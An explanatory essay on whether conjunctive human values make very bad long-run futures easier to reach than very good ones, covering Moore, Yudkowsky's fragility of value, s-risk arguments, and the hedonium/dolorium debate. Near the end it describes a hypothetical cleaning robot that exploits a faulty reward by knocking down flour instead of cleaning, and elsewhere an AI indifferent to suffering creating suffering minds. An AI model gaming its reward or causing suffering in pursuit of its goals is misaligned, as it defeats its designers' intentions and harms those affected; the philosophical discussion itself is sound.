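# Conjunctive human values, and whether very bad outcomes are easier to reach than very good ones

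## The argument and the terms it needs

Most people value several things for their own sake, such as happiness, freedom, understanding the world, friendship, and variety in their lives. Some writers on the long-run future argue from this that if a very good world must contain all of these things, while one of them going badly wrong is enough to make a world very bad, then very bad worlds may be easier to reach than very good ones. The argument belongs to value theory, the part of philosophy that asks what makes outcomes good or bad, but it also matters in practice, because the more likely a very bad future is, and the worse it would be, the weaker the case for just making sure that there is a future at all.

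The short form of the argument dates from a 2017 online discussion of *S-risks* (2017), a conference talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group whose main concern is preventing suffering in cosmically significant amounts. An s-risk is a risk of such suffering. One participant said that a person might think a universe full of suffering insects very undesirable without seeing great merit in a universe full of happy ones. The participant then suggested more generally that if human values are a conjunction of many values, a universe in which one value scores far below zero and the others score zero is probably easier to make than one in which every value scores high. The participant had not seen the argument in writing and was still trying to work it out. Others in the discussion suggested that an AI with almost the right values might do more harm than an indifferent one.

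The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) makes a similar argument based on counting possible arrangements of matter. Arguably, fewer arrangements are things people would value highly on reflection than amount to strong suffering or some other serious evil. So, other things equal, a process that aims at neither will produce the evil more often. If human values are conjunctive, that would explain why so few arrangements are highly valued.

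### The vocabulary

Suppose that Ruth and an old friend rent a cottage in the hills for a weekend. Ruth wants to enjoy herself, to be with someone who really is her friend, to decide for herself how to spend the two days, and to see country she has not seen before. Each of these is a value component, one of the several things that a person values for its own sake. Real lists are much longer. The one in *complexity of value* includes peace, security, adventure and good reputation, and it ends in an "etc." because a great many values may be missing. *Complexity of value* also offers the hypothesis that natural selection turned separate pressures into separate psychological drives, which now operate without regard to their original function, so there is no reason to expect them to reduce to one thing. But this is a claim about origins, and drives with separate origins could still all matter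 only for the pleasure they bring.

An outcome is conjunctive if it requires all of several conditions to hold, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. According to the argument, a wonderful weekend is conjunctive because Ruth needs the enjoyment, the friend, the freedom and the new country. A terrible weekend is disjunctive because one problem, such as a kidney stone on Friday night, is enough to cause it even if the rest of the weekend goes well.

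Calling a weekend good or bad, rather than better or worse than another, requires a zero point, an outcome that counts as neither good nor bad. For Ruth, two days of dreamless sleep would be a fair choice. For whole worlds, the usual choice is a world without minds. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use a simple scale with +1 for a predominantly happy life, 0 for never existing and −1 for a predominantly unhappy life. On that scale, a world is worse than an empty one if unhappy lives outnumber happy ones. Because the scale has only one component, one must add others before the present argument can apply to it.

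The components also differ in whether they are internal states, which are within a mind, or external states, which are outside it. The pain of the kidney stone is internal, while whether Ruth's friend is a real friend is external. Suppose Ruth's brother, worried that she is lonely, has for years paid the friend to spend time with her. If Ruth never finds out, her internal states may be the same as they would have been with a real friend, but something external that she wanted is missing.

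Hedonists and pluralists disagree about this weekend. Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. PhilPapers' *value pluralism*, an entry in an online index of philosophical writing, classes it as monist, meaning that it has a single basic value. For a hedonist, the weekend with the paid companion is exactly as good as the one with the real friend if it feels the same. Pluralists hold that several different things are good or bad in themselves, and in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, these values "are not reducible to each other or to a super value". A pluralist can therefore say that Ruth has lost something even though she will never miss it. The Stanford entry also notes that pluralists must explain how the different values relate and how anyone can compare them. Here that means finding a combination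 rule, which is a function that turns scores on the separate components into one overall value.

### The premises

With these terms in hand, one can set the argument out as follows.

1. People value several things for their own sake, and these things do not reduce to one.
2. A world is very good only if it scores high on every value component.
3. A world is strongly negative if it scores very low on one value component while the others stand at zero.
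4. It is easier to bring about one extreme score than to bring about many extreme scores together.
5. Therefore, strongly negative worlds are easier to reach than very good ones.

Premise 1 is pluralism, which a hedonist rejects. If value has only one component, there is nothing for a conjunction to join. Pluralism alone does not yield premises 2 and 3, which are claims about the combination rule. According to them, a very low score on one component is enough to make a world very bad, but a very high score on one component is not enough to make a world very good. A pluralist could deny premise 2 by holding that friendship and freedom matter separately from pleasure, but that enough pleasure makes up for the lack of them.

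Premise 3 covers only cases where the others stand at zero, so it excludes mixed worlds, in which something terrible happens alongside much that is good. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the extreme example of a future with 10^35 happy individuals to which some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. The addition is an s-risk because the suffering is immense. Yet there are ten billion happy individuals for every unhappy one, and on many combination rules the world as a whole is still very good. Premise 3 does not apply to such a future, so anyone who wants to count it as strongly negative needs a stronger premise, for instance that no amount of good can make up for extreme suffering.

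The strength of premise 4, which looks like common sense, depends on what "easier" means and on whether an extremely bad score is as hard to reach as an extremely good one.

### Worthless worlds and strongly negative worlds

Suppose that the friend cancels, it rains until Monday, and Ruth sits indoors feeling nothing in particular. The weekend has failed on every component, and it is about as good as two days of sleep. A strongly negative outcome is far below the zero point, like the weekend with the kidney stone, and not merely worthless like this one.

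The difference matters because the pessimistic conclusion needs premise 3 as well as premise 2. If a very good world needs every component, then most of the worlds that might come about are not very good, but nearly all of them might be empty or dull rather than bad. A well-known thesis about the fragility of value holds that leaving out one component could lose most of the value of the future. This thesis is also about lost value, and it could be true even if no worlds were strongly negative.

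Sotala and Gloor make the same distinction. They say earlier writing on the risks of superintelligent AI focused on human extinction and on what they call value extinction, in which some form of humanity survives but the AI in control follows values that all present-day humans would consider worthless. In both cases the future supposedly has no value. They argue that on many value systems a future can also have negative value, by analogy with individual lives, where people speak of fates worse than death. They cite a survey of hospitalised patients with severe illness, in which a majority of respondents rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. None of these conditions consists simply of pain. The respondents were judging prospective conditions, which people may misjudge, but Sotala and Gloor also note that some people in adverse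 conditions have chosen euthanasia where it is legal. This evidence is about individual lives, and death is not quite the same zero point as never having existed. Still, it makes the idea of a score below zero hard to dismiss.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, also considers astronomical suffering, extinction and the failure to create positive value separately, partly because measures that reduce one risk may increase another. Preventing extinction, for example, removes one way the world could end up empty, but the world that follows could still be good, worthless or strongly negative.

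### Four meanings of "easier"

People who say that bad worlds are easier to reach than good ones can have at least four things in mind.

They may mean that bad worlds are more likely by chance. The conjunction has its most obvious effect on this reading. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of Ruth's four value components has a one in ten chance of going very well, a one in ten chance of going very badly and an eight in ten chance of ending near zero, and that the four are independent. The chance that all four go very well is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. The chance that exactly one goes very badly while the other three end near zero is 4 × 0.1 × 0.8^3, or about one in five. The terrible weekend is therefore about two thousand times as likely as the wonderful one, even though each component is as likely to go very well as very badly. This result depends heavily on independence. If a single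 cause makes all four components rise and fall together, a weekend on which everything goes very well and one on which everything goes very badly are equally likely, at one in ten each.

They may mean that bad worlds are simpler to specify. An instruction to cause Ruth severe pain fits in a line, but one that would secure her a wonderful weekend would have to mention the friend, the freedom, the unfamiliar valley and whatever else she had forgotten to list. However, the complexity of a set of values is different from the complexity of the world that would satisfy them. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* describes a hypothetical alien with all the values of a typical human and one more, a consuming wish to fill the universe with "orgasmium". This is much the same as hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. The alien's values would take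 longer to write down than a human's, but the world it wished for could be described very briefly. The length of a list of value components is therefore a poor guide to how intricate the best world would be.

A different claim is that a given amount of badness takes less matter, energy or time to produce than the same amount of goodness. Another is that the worst possible world is worse than the best possible world is good. Classical utilitarians, who rank outcomes by total happiness minus total suffering, reject this last asymmetry for equal numbers of comparable lives. As Sotala and Gloor put it, such a theory may count 10^20 humans living happy lives as being as good as 10^20 humans living miserable lives are bad. This compares the value of the lives, but doesn't settle which of the two worlds is more likely or would take fewer resources to produce.

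An outcome can be easy in one of these senses and hard in another. Suppose the door of Ruth's cottage has a lock with a four-digit code. Someone who presses keys at random has one chance in 10,000 of opening it, the same odds as for the wonderful weekend above, but the right code takes no more effort to enter than a wrong one and is no longer to write down. One participant in the 2017 discussion similarly objected that the extra ingredients of a good world, beyond pleasure, might be complex and yet require little mass or energy. A stubbed toe is likely, simple to describe and takes almost no resources, but it barely moves the weekend below zero.

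The conclusion in line 5, that bad worlds are in one sense more likely than good ones, does not imply that the future is bad in expectation. An outcome's contribution to expected value is its probability multiplied by its distance from the zero point. Even if the terrible weekend is two thousand times as likely as the wonderful one, it counts for less when the wonderful one is more than two thousand times as far from zero.

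Three positions on the argument have emerged. Defenders of the conjunctive view largely accept that very bad worlds are easier to reach, because great goods need many things and great evils need only one. The symmetric view holds that good and bad are alike in what they require, the resources they take and how extreme they can get, provided one compares pleasures and pains of similar intensity. Others grant that very good worlds may be a small share of the possible ones, but reply that people try to bring about good futures and seldom bad ones, so the number of ways to fall short matters less than it would if nobody were trying.

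## The case that great goods need many things and great evils only one

The idea that a good thing needs everything in place, while one fault is enough to spoil it, is much older than worries about the far future. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (II.6), Aristotle says of virtue that one can fail in many ways but succeed in only one, so it is easy to miss the mark and hard to hit it. A brave person, for example, fears the right things, at the right time and to the right degree, and someone can fall short of bravery by getting any of these wrong.

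Medieval scholastic philosophers had a rule that good comes from a complete cause and evil from any single defect. Thomas Aquinas takes it from Pseudo-Dionysius, a Christian writer of around the year 500, and applies it to actions in the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, question 18). Giving money to the poor is a good kind of act, but a person who gives out of vanity acts badly, because a good act must also have a good aim.

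Both remarks support something like premise 2, that a very good world must score high on every value component, but they give little support to premise 3, that one very low score can make a world strongly negative. The vain donor's act is defective, but the poor still have the money. If any lapse from full goodness counts as evil, evil is easier to reach almost by definition, but most of it will be mild.

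### Moore on great goods and great evils

In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) compared great goods with great evils. He imagined a thing existing alone in the universe and asked whether its existence would be good. He combined this method with the principle of organic unities, according to which the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, or even be proportional to it.

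The greatest goods he found in this way were the enjoyment of beautiful things and affection between people, and each has several parts. The emotion that suits Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would have little or no value if the listener were aware of none of the notes. Hearing every note would not be enough either if the listener missed the melodic and harmonic relations between them. Affection requires still more, because the person loved must really have admirable qualities.

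True belief also adds a great deal of value. Moore imagined one person eternally enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, none of which exists, and he judged that universe greatly inferior to one where they were real. He still thought that love of beautiful things or good people was a great good even when its objects were imaginary. So a great good of this kind requires the emotion and the awareness, while true belief makes it better but isn't necessary.

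These conjunctions lie within a single state of mind, and Moore did not hold that a very good world must contain every kind of good. If Ruth spent the weekend alone instead of with her friend, her enjoyment of hills she knew to be real would still be a great good by his test. He thought freedom, which many people would list as a component of value, was valuable only as a means. He even allowed that the best possible world might leave some goods out, since a whole can be worth more without one of its parts. Moore did expect any world that contained all the great goods to be vastly complex, because there are so many of them. But his view supports a weaker claim than premise 2, because although any one great good needs several things together, there are many alternative great goods.

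On the other side of the ledger he put three classes of great evil. The table sets them beside the goods.

| State of mind | What the person is aware of | Attitude that it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of beauty | Something beautiful | Admiration |
| Personal affection | A good person | Love |
| Cruelty, lasciviousness | Something evil or ugly | Enjoyment |
| Hatred, envy, contempt | Something good or beautiful | Hatred |
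| Pain | The pain itself | None |

Most of these evils are therefore as complex as the goods. Cruelty, for instance, requires both the thought of another's pain and delight in it. Moore judged it equally odious whether the victim is real or imaginary, and he thought it grows worse as the delight grows, even if the pain stays the same. He also concluded that a universe made up solely of minds absorbed in cruelty or lust would be far worse than no universe at all. Such a universe would count here as a strongly negative outcome that comes from a complex evil.

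Pain is the one exception. According to Moore, the consciousness of intense pain can be a great evil by itself, whereas the consciousness of intense pleasure is by itself at most a slight good. Pain is simpler than the other great evils because it needs no further emotion directed at an object, and the object of which the person is aware can be absolutely simple.

He also noticed that the value of pleasure depends much more on what comes with it than the badness of pain does. Pleasure adds far more to a good whole than it is worth alone, so enjoying a friend's company is much better than the separate values of the friendship and the pleasure would suggest. Pain adds only its own badness to a bad whole, and may even make the whole less bad, as when a wicked person suffers as a punishment.

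Moore foresaw the complaint that this asymmetry is untidy. He wrote that ethics would be simpler if pain were exactly as bad as pleasure is good, but that nobody is entitled to assume the truth is symmetrical. That is a fair reply to that objection, but his own asymmetry rests on his verdicts about particular imagined cases, many of which he conceded would seem arbitrary. A hedonist can use the same method and get a different result, by imagining a universe of nothing but intense pleasure and judging it wonderful.

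### Complex values and fragile values

The conjunctive view now rests mainly on the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He asked which parts a valuable future needs, much as Moore had asked about a valuable state of mind. He imagined that a very powerful mind controls the future and that this mind's values are nearly complete but lack one component.

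In Yudkowsky's first example, the mind lacks boredom, the human dislike of repetition. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Yudkowsky denied that any intelligent being would want variety. An agent that simply wants as much as possible of something has reason to explore for a while, then settle on the best option it has found and repeat it. He considered the desire for novelty for its own sake a peculiarity that evolution happened to give humans.

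Another of Yudkowsky's imagined minds wants the feelings that humans enjoy but does not care what they are about. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. This extends the case of Ruth's paid companion to the whole of life. The reverse case is a mind that cares about everything humans care about except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky was not certain that such a mind is possible, but he thought that a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be".

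He claims that more than one component of value is indispensable, but he also says that losing some others would not destroy all value. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the top three on a short list of qualities, and says that losing any quality on the list would remove most of the future's expected value. He adds that if an alien species had evolved just these few, humans might want to be friends with it. So the conjunction could be fairly short, and a good future may need less than the long list in *complexity of value* suggests.

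Fragility is a different thesis from complexity of value, which holds only that a few simple rules cannot sum up what humans care about. *Complexity of value* compares fragility with a telephone number, where dialling nine of the ten digits correctly does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the friend they wanted. Human values could be complex without being fragile. If there were a hundred values that simply added up, and each contributed about equally, losing one would remove about a hundredth of the total. The fragility thesis therefore needs a claim about how values combine, as well as the claim that there are many of them.

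Complexity does help with a different weakness in the argument. The long odds against Ruth's wonderful weekend assumed that her value components were independent, and the complexity thesis gives a reason to doubt that such components tend to occur together. Finding the truth plausibly has a common core, so an AI that learned to answer many different problems correctly would probably answer new ones correctly too. On the view set out in *complexity of value*, what is good has many independent parts and no common core, so an AI that does good things in three kinds of situation may do the wrong thing in a fourth. The evidence for this is modest. *Complexity of value* grants that nobody can establish the thesis definitely without first settling what moral claims are about, and it bases the intuition on the fact that lists of human values have more than one item, many of which seem hard to define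 simply.

People who first hear of the problem of making a very capable AI turn out well often propose a simple design that they think would be enough. Yudkowsky (2011) argued in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* that the problem is solvable, but not by simple means, and that a wise approach would have the AI learn human values in detail and then refine them. On this view, success needs a great deal of information, and a mind without it has no particular reason to produce a good outcome.

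### From a missing good to a great evil

None of these futures is terrible. Yudkowsky calls them dull, pointless and null, and his standard image of failure is a universe tiled with paperclips. In one of his examples, a mind replays a single experience for ever, but it is one that humans would enjoy. In another, the universe has no consciousness and so cannot contain any pain, which means that on most views its value is exactly zero. *Complexity of value* likewise predicts that an AI that does not respect human values would produce perhaps "just a dull, boring loss".

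Fragility supports premise 2 but not premise 3, because losing a component removes value without pushing any score far below zero.

The conjunctive view closes this gap with an extra premise:

*At least one great evil is complete in itself, so that enough of it makes a world strongly negative even if the world contains nothing else of value or disvalue.*

Pain is the obvious candidate, and Moore's exception for pain amounts to this premise. Its effect is clearest when agony replaces enjoyment in Yudkowsky's examples. If a mind replays one agonising experience until the end of time, the future is bad, not just without value. Repetition took the worth out of the pleasant experience, but it does not relieve the agony. Removing the objects of the feelings does not help either, since someone who grieves for a child who never existed is still grieving. Of the three omissions, only the loss of consciousness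 would prevent the evil as surely as it prevents the good.

The claim that a great evil needs only one thing means that it doesn't require any particular level of the other components of value. Large-scale agony still has many preconditions, including a conscious mind, a body or something that functions as one, and time. But it is no less an evil if freedom, knowledge, friendship and variety are all absent.

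Even with the extra premise, how often failed futures would contain such an evil depends on which component is missing. A mind without boredom might be harmless, but a mind without sympathy has no reason to avoid causing pain when pain is useful to it. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that an AI whose goals include no concern for suffering would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit to those goals, and mentions worker robots and simulations of Earth's past as possible cases. It finds some weak support in the history of life, since natural selection, which also operates without regard to suffering, produced vast amounts of it in wild animals. That is a real example of unintended suffering, though natural selection also produced animals that enjoy themselves.

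### Counting arrangements and counting routes

The Center on Long-Term Risk combines the two halves of the argument by comparing the number of good and bad arrangements of matter. It bases the claim that few are good on Yudkowsky's 2011 work on complexity and fragility, and relies on an example for the claim that more are bad.

The example is a Boltzmann brain, a brain that random motions of particles happen to assemble, with no past and usually no future. If such a brain enjoyed a few seconds of intense happiness, many people would not care strongly, because the happiness would belong to no actual life and satisfy no actual preference about how the world should be. But the same people might well be troubled if the brain spent those seconds in agony. This closely resembles Moore's method of imagining a thing in isolation, except that the isolated thing might in principle arise physically.

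The whole count depends on this example. It compares arrangements that people would value *highly, on reflection* with arrangements that contain *some sort of* strong suffering or disvalue, so the good side has to meet a more demanding standard. If brief, disconnected happiness counted as a great good, then for every brain in agony there could be a blissful one, and the two sets might be about equal in size. The different standards are fair only if people are right to care less about the blissful brain. The number of arrangements also doesn't determine how likely they are. Even a process that neither favors nor avoids suffering produces some arrangements far more often than others, and the vast majority of arrangements contain no minds at all.

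The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that many of the processes that might create suffering by accident could also create pleasure by accident. It answers that the risks are more likely to outweigh the benefits for anyone who gives at least some priority to preventing suffering. But that priority is a further value judgement, which does not follow from counting good and bad arrangements.

A participant in the 2017 discussion wrote that, for most people, positive value is complex and creating it is conjunctive, while disvalue is disjunctive. A highly positive future would have to remove, or at least greatly reduce, physical pain, boredom, injustice, loneliness, certain kinds of inequality, death and so on. Dystopia could result from any one of many causes, such as sadistic programmers, a mistake in giving an AI its values, an AI that fails to keep its values stable as it modifies itself,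 or a totalitarian regime.

This comment makes two claims. The first, about what a good world must be like, repeats premise 2. The second is about how many routes lead to a bad one. Many routes can make disaster likely even when each is improbable. If there were twenty independent routes to a terrible future, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The figure would be lower if the routes shared a cause, and 2% if all twenty happened together or not at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk also argues that many improbable routes can make a bad outcome likely, and adds that people tend to underestimate the probability of such disjunctions.

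There may also be many routes to a very good future, even if it has to satisfy several conditions. Someone who wants a house with a garden, a view and a short walk to work may have fifty to choose from. The participant recognized a version of this problem, in that an AI with the right values would achieve all the good things at once, which makes the long list less daunting. The reply was that building such an AI is itself a highly conjunctive task. If so, the conjunction is in the steps for reaching the good world rather than in its contents, and the strength of the argument depends on how hard those steps are.

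The same comment draws on fiction, claiming that even a writer with little talent can invent a convincing dystopia, while hardly anyone can describe a true utopia in detail. Moore had similarly observed that inventors of utopias mostly leave out the great evils of the present and pay too little attention to whether what remains is any good, and that philosophers who describe heaven tend to omit many things of great value. This fits the conjunctive view, since a description that has to include many goods is easy to get wrong. But it is weak evidence, because stories need conflict, readers differ more about what they would enjoy than about what they would dread, and a convincing description of a place isn't a guide to how likely that place is to exist.

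If great evils are simple, they should also be easier to avoid on purpose. Someone else in the discussion suggested that working out what consciousness is and telling an AI what suffering means might prevent the worst futures all at once, without having to specify the rest of human values. The Center on Long-Term Risk reasons similarly. It compares creating vast happiness without vast suffering to hitting a bull's-eye in the space of possible outcomes, and says that steering away from the very bad regions could be easier. Very bad outcomes could therefore be easy to reach by accident and still be easy to avoid deliberately.

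### The general thesis about complexity and disvalue

Chi (2024), in *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk*, uses these ideas to argue that two common beliefs are hard to reconcile with a third. Many people believe that the best things are complex, a mixture of meaning, friendship, love, beauty and more, and would not be satisfied with something like rats on heroin. Often the same people believe that extreme pain is both simple and extremely bad. Yet they also say that good and bad are roughly symmetric, and give this as a reason not to concentrate on s-risks. Chi finds these beliefs hard to reconcile partly because complex goods may take more energy to produce than suffering does. Chi explicitly exempts people who think that the worst suffering is itself complex.

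The post offers two further reasons for giving more weight to very bad futures, neither of which depends on a conjunction of values. One is uncertainty about which moral views are correct. In Chi's experience, people usually think the worst suffering is most likely as bad as the best happiness is good, but they give some probability to its being worse. Hardly anyone gives as much probability to the happiness mattering more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth is 60% confident that the two are equal and 40% confident that the suffering is ten times as weighty. If she fixes the value of the happiness at 1, the expected badness of the suffering is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6. If she fixes the badness of the suffering at 1, the expected value of the happiness is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, which makes the suffering only about 1.6 times as weighty. The suffering weighs more in both cases, but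 how much more depends on an arbitrary choice of unit.

The other reason concerns preferences, and Chi is much less confident about it. If satisfying a preference were good in itself, it might be ideal to create huge numbers of people who crave green cubes and then give them the cubes. Chi finds this bizarre. But creating such people and withholding the cubes does seem bad. One way to respect both reactions is anti-frustrationism, the view that the unsatisfied preferences of future people count against a world while their satisfied ones do not count in its favour. On that view, satisfied preferences cannot raise a world's value above zero, so the asymmetry is far more drastic than any that follows from complexity.

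The best objection to the complexity argument came from calebp, a commenter on the post, who pointed out that each complex good has an opposite that seems just as complex, as hostility is to friendship and hate is to love. A computer program that made two simulated robots recognisable as enemies would not obviously be shorter than one that made them recognisable as friends. Moore would have agreed about hatred, which he listed as a complex evil.

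Another commenter, MichaelStJules, replied that the argument does not deny this. Some evils are complex, but extreme suffering is simple, and almost everyone agrees that it can be extremely bad. People do not agree as widely about any equally simple good. Many would discount the joy of someone who falsely believes that a partner loves them, but few would discount agony much because it rested on a false belief. This defence seems right. Very bad outcomes are easy to reach if even one great evil is, and adding complex evils to the list does not change that. The asymmetry would disappear if some good were as simple as pain and as good as pain is bad, and intense pleasure is the only serious candidate.

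Lukas Gloor, Sotala's co-author, added in the same discussion that the evils also combine more easily than the goods. Many people want their dealings with others in a utopia to be genuine, so a private simulation filled with characters who exist only to react to them would not be enough. A dystopia doesn't need genuine company, variety or freedom, and lacking them may make it more horrifying. On this account, the failures that would remove the value of a good world tend to make a bad world worse, or at least no better.

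A commenter called River objected that decisions should depend on the expected amounts of happiness and suffering, not on how the best possible happiness compares with the worst possible suffering. Chi agreed that the post was about the range of outcomes, not their expectation, and had only meant to answer people who assume the range is symmetric. The Center on Long-Term Risk also concedes that, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally, it expects the future to contain more happiness than suffering, and plausibly quite a bit more. Most of that expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures with enormous amounts of it, so the median future is less likely to be positive.

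## The case that good and bad are symmetric

Defenders of the symmetric view think intense pleasure is as simple as pain and can be as good as pain is bad. They can accept that nobody has yet felt a pleasure to match the worst pains, because their claim is about what minds could feel if someone designed them to feel it.

### Pleasure and pain per joule

The usual starting point is Carl Shulman's short blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). Shulman considers how classical utilitarians who equate happiness with pleasure might judge the loss if an asteroid killed everyone. The answer depends on how much pleasure and pain the future would otherwise hold. Present-day life is a bad basis for estimating this, because all life on Earth uses only a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy output, and animal nervous systems use only part of that. Very efficient computers could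 also run emulations of those nervous systems (software that does the same work) using much less energy.

An engineer could go further and strip conscious software down to just the features that produce pleasure or pain. Running the pleasure version on efficient hardware would give hedonium, a name that Shulman coined along with dolorium, its counterpart for pain. If a civilisation settled the galaxy and put more than a trivial share of its resources into either, the result would dwarf all the pleasure and pain of humans and other animals. A hedonistic utilitarian could therefore approximate the value of the future like this:

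value ≈ H × (joules that go into hedonium) − D × (joules that go into dolorium)

Here H is the number of units of pleasure that hedonium yields per joule, and D is the number of units of pain that dolorium yields per joule.

By default, Shulman expects H to equal D. Perhaps a feeling counts as pleasure or pain only if the mind that has it can reflect on it, remember it and let it influence decisions. Hedonium and dolorium would then both need the equipment for all of this, and Shulman sees no reason why the demands should differ.

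Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a civilisation puts 1% of its energy into hedonium and 0.1% into dolorium. If H equals D, this produces ten units of pleasure for every unit of pain. If D is ten times H, the two cancel out, and if D is higher still, the result is worse than an empty galaxy. Shulman concluded that if H equals D, hedonistic utilitarians need only expect moderately more hedonium than dolorium for pleasure to outweigh pain, and he thought even quite weak benevolence could achieve that.

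For a hedonist, then, premise 2 is false. A galaxy of hedonium would be very good even without friendship, freedom or variety, so a great good would need only one thing, just as a great evil does.

### Why human experience may be a poor guide

Most people would not accept an hour of torture in exchange for an hour of any pleasure they have known. Shulman thought this reflected the history of the human species rather than the limits of what is possible. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later explained it, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), by how much an animal can gain or lose in a short time. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments may lose every remaining chance to reproduce. A meal or sexual encounter has less at stake per second, since starving takes weeks and a minute of mating produces few offspring on average. Natural selection may therefore have favoured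 pains that motivate more strongly, second for second, than pleasures do.

It also kept pleasures short. Hunger limits the enjoyment of food, boredom and tolerance wear down the enjoyment of almost anything that lasts, and the pleasure of high status is scarce because only a few people can have high status. The designers of a digital mind would not have to copy these limits. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that such minds could feel pleasures "as intensely rewarding as the worst torments are disrewarding", though they call this more speculative than letting minds spend more time in happy states humans already know.

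Gwern, a commenter on Shulman's post, saw no reason to expect symmetry, because far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and because stimulating a peripheral nerve is enough to cause horrific pain while pleasure seems hard to induce. Shulman replied that evolution attached pain to malfunction, and that a body has many more ways to malfunction than to work well. Damage is also local and easy to detect, so it makes sense for certain nerves to lead almost directly to pain, whereas what is good for an animal is harder to identify. Ruth's kidney stone hurts because her nervous system connects a blocked ureter with agony, but an artificial mind could connect damage with pain differently or not at all.

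Tomasik (2015), who gives priority to reducing suffering, concluded in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* that the two look fairly symmetric in principle, because most components of one have a counterpart in the other. An animal learns from pain not to repeat what it did, and from pleasure to do it again. Both create strong memories and prompt planning, either to end the feeling or to prolong it. The hormones and bodily changes match less neatly, but it is doubtful that they are what makes suffering bad or happiness good.

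These replies remove several reasons for thinking that D is larger than H, but they do much less to show that the two are equal. Similarly, someone who has no idea which of two strangers is taller would be foolish to bet that they are exactly the same height. In the invented galaxy above, an error by a factor of ten is enough to eliminate the entire value of the future.

### What the comparison counts

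Knutsson's (2017) main objection was that nobody has explained what the units of pleasure and pain are. He asked his readers to imagine a debate over whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, with fear measured in "fearons" and pride in "pridons". That debate cannot begin until someone defines a unit of each, and he suspected that the same might be true of pleasure and pain. He did not dispute that someone could create beings with far more pleasure and pain than humans can feel.

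Philosophers have proposed measuring feelings in just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a subject can detect. Experimenters could perhaps get people to report such differences in moderate pleasures and pains. It is less clear how anyone would do this with a fish, and even less clear with hardware that does not exist. Knutsson added that a machine might go through an enormous number of barely detectable differences without seeming to suffer severely, so a high count might not indicate severe suffering.

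Moen's *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* offers a possible answer. It defends what Moen calls dimensionalism, the theory that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary, as hot and cold are opposite sides of temperature. If that is right, we can meaningfully place a pleasure and a pain on the same scale. But the scale need not extend equally far in both directions. The Celsius scale stops about 273 degrees below zero and runs to many millions of degrees above it. Its zero is also a convention, and Tomasik raises a similar problem about where to put the neutral point for simple learning machines. Suppose a machine receives rewards between 0 and 1. Its good and bad moments can balance if 0.5 counts as neutral, but if 1 does, nearly everything that happens to it is suffering.

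Shulman had suggested that symmetry seems to hold when judged by agents' choices, or by how many neurons or their equivalents a feeling involves. Knutsson couldn't see how such data would show that H equals D. Counting neurons helps only once there is some way to tell that a given pleasure and a given pain are the same size. If Shulman meant the choices of living humans, those come from minds that he considers a poor guide.

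If the objection about units makes it meaningless to say that a joule can produce as much pleasure as pain, it also makes it meaningless to say that a joule can produce more pain. Defenders of the conjunctive view would then have to rely on the other senses of "easier", such as bad worlds being more likely.

Knutsson also pointed out that H and D are rates, like miles per hour, and leave out what it takes to make the hardware and its software. Dolorium might be easier to invent than hedonium even if both ran equally well afterwards. The design effort hardly matters for a civilisation that has settled a galaxy and means to fill it with one or the other, because the design only has to be done once. It matters much more for accidents, because if dolorium is easier to invent, someone is more likely to make it while trying to make something else.

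His remaining objection is that equal totals of pleasure and pain can differ in intensity. Hardware that produces 100 units of pleasure could give one mind a pleasure of intensity 100, or a hundred minds a pleasure of intensity 1 each. A hedonistic utilitarian has no preference between the two. So H could equal D even if dolorium worked best as agony and hedonium worked best as mild contentment spread over a great many minds. People who think that no number of mild pleasures can make up for one agony would find little comfort in that symmetry. Shulman and Bostrom's later paper addresses intensity mainly by arguing that designers could escape the limits evolution set, which leaves open how far they could go in either direction.

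### Why evolution would block the routes to pleasure

In *Hedonic asymmetries* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano began with the puzzle behind the conjunctive view: boredom and the wish for joy to be real and meaningful make a wonderful life hard to create, but nothing similar protects anyone from a terrible one. He accepted part of the usual explanation, that the worst things that can quickly happen to an animal are much worse than the best are good, and that random events are more likely to harm an animal than to help it. He thought a further explanation was at least as important. It concerns reinforcement learning, a method of training an agent by giving it numerical rewards for what it does.

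Suppose a cleaning robot looks after a building with 100 rooms and learns to collect as many points as it can. It should get one point for each room it cleans. If a faulty sensor gives it no point for the pantry, it learns to skip the pantry and cleans the other 99 rooms. If the fault instead gives it ten points each time it knocks a bag of flour off the pantry shelf, it has no reason to clean anything. It spends the day knocking down flour, and all 100 rooms are dirty. Both cases involve a single fault, but the reward that is too high does far more damage than the reward that is too low.

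The difference arises because the robot seeks high rewards, so it will keep returning to behaviour whose reward is mistakenly high and mostly avoid behaviour whose reward is mistakenly low. Christiano notes that the difference depends on the behaviour with the unfairly low reward being fairly rare and not the only way to succeed. If the pantry held the only tap in the building, it would also be a disaster for the robot to lose interest in the pantry.

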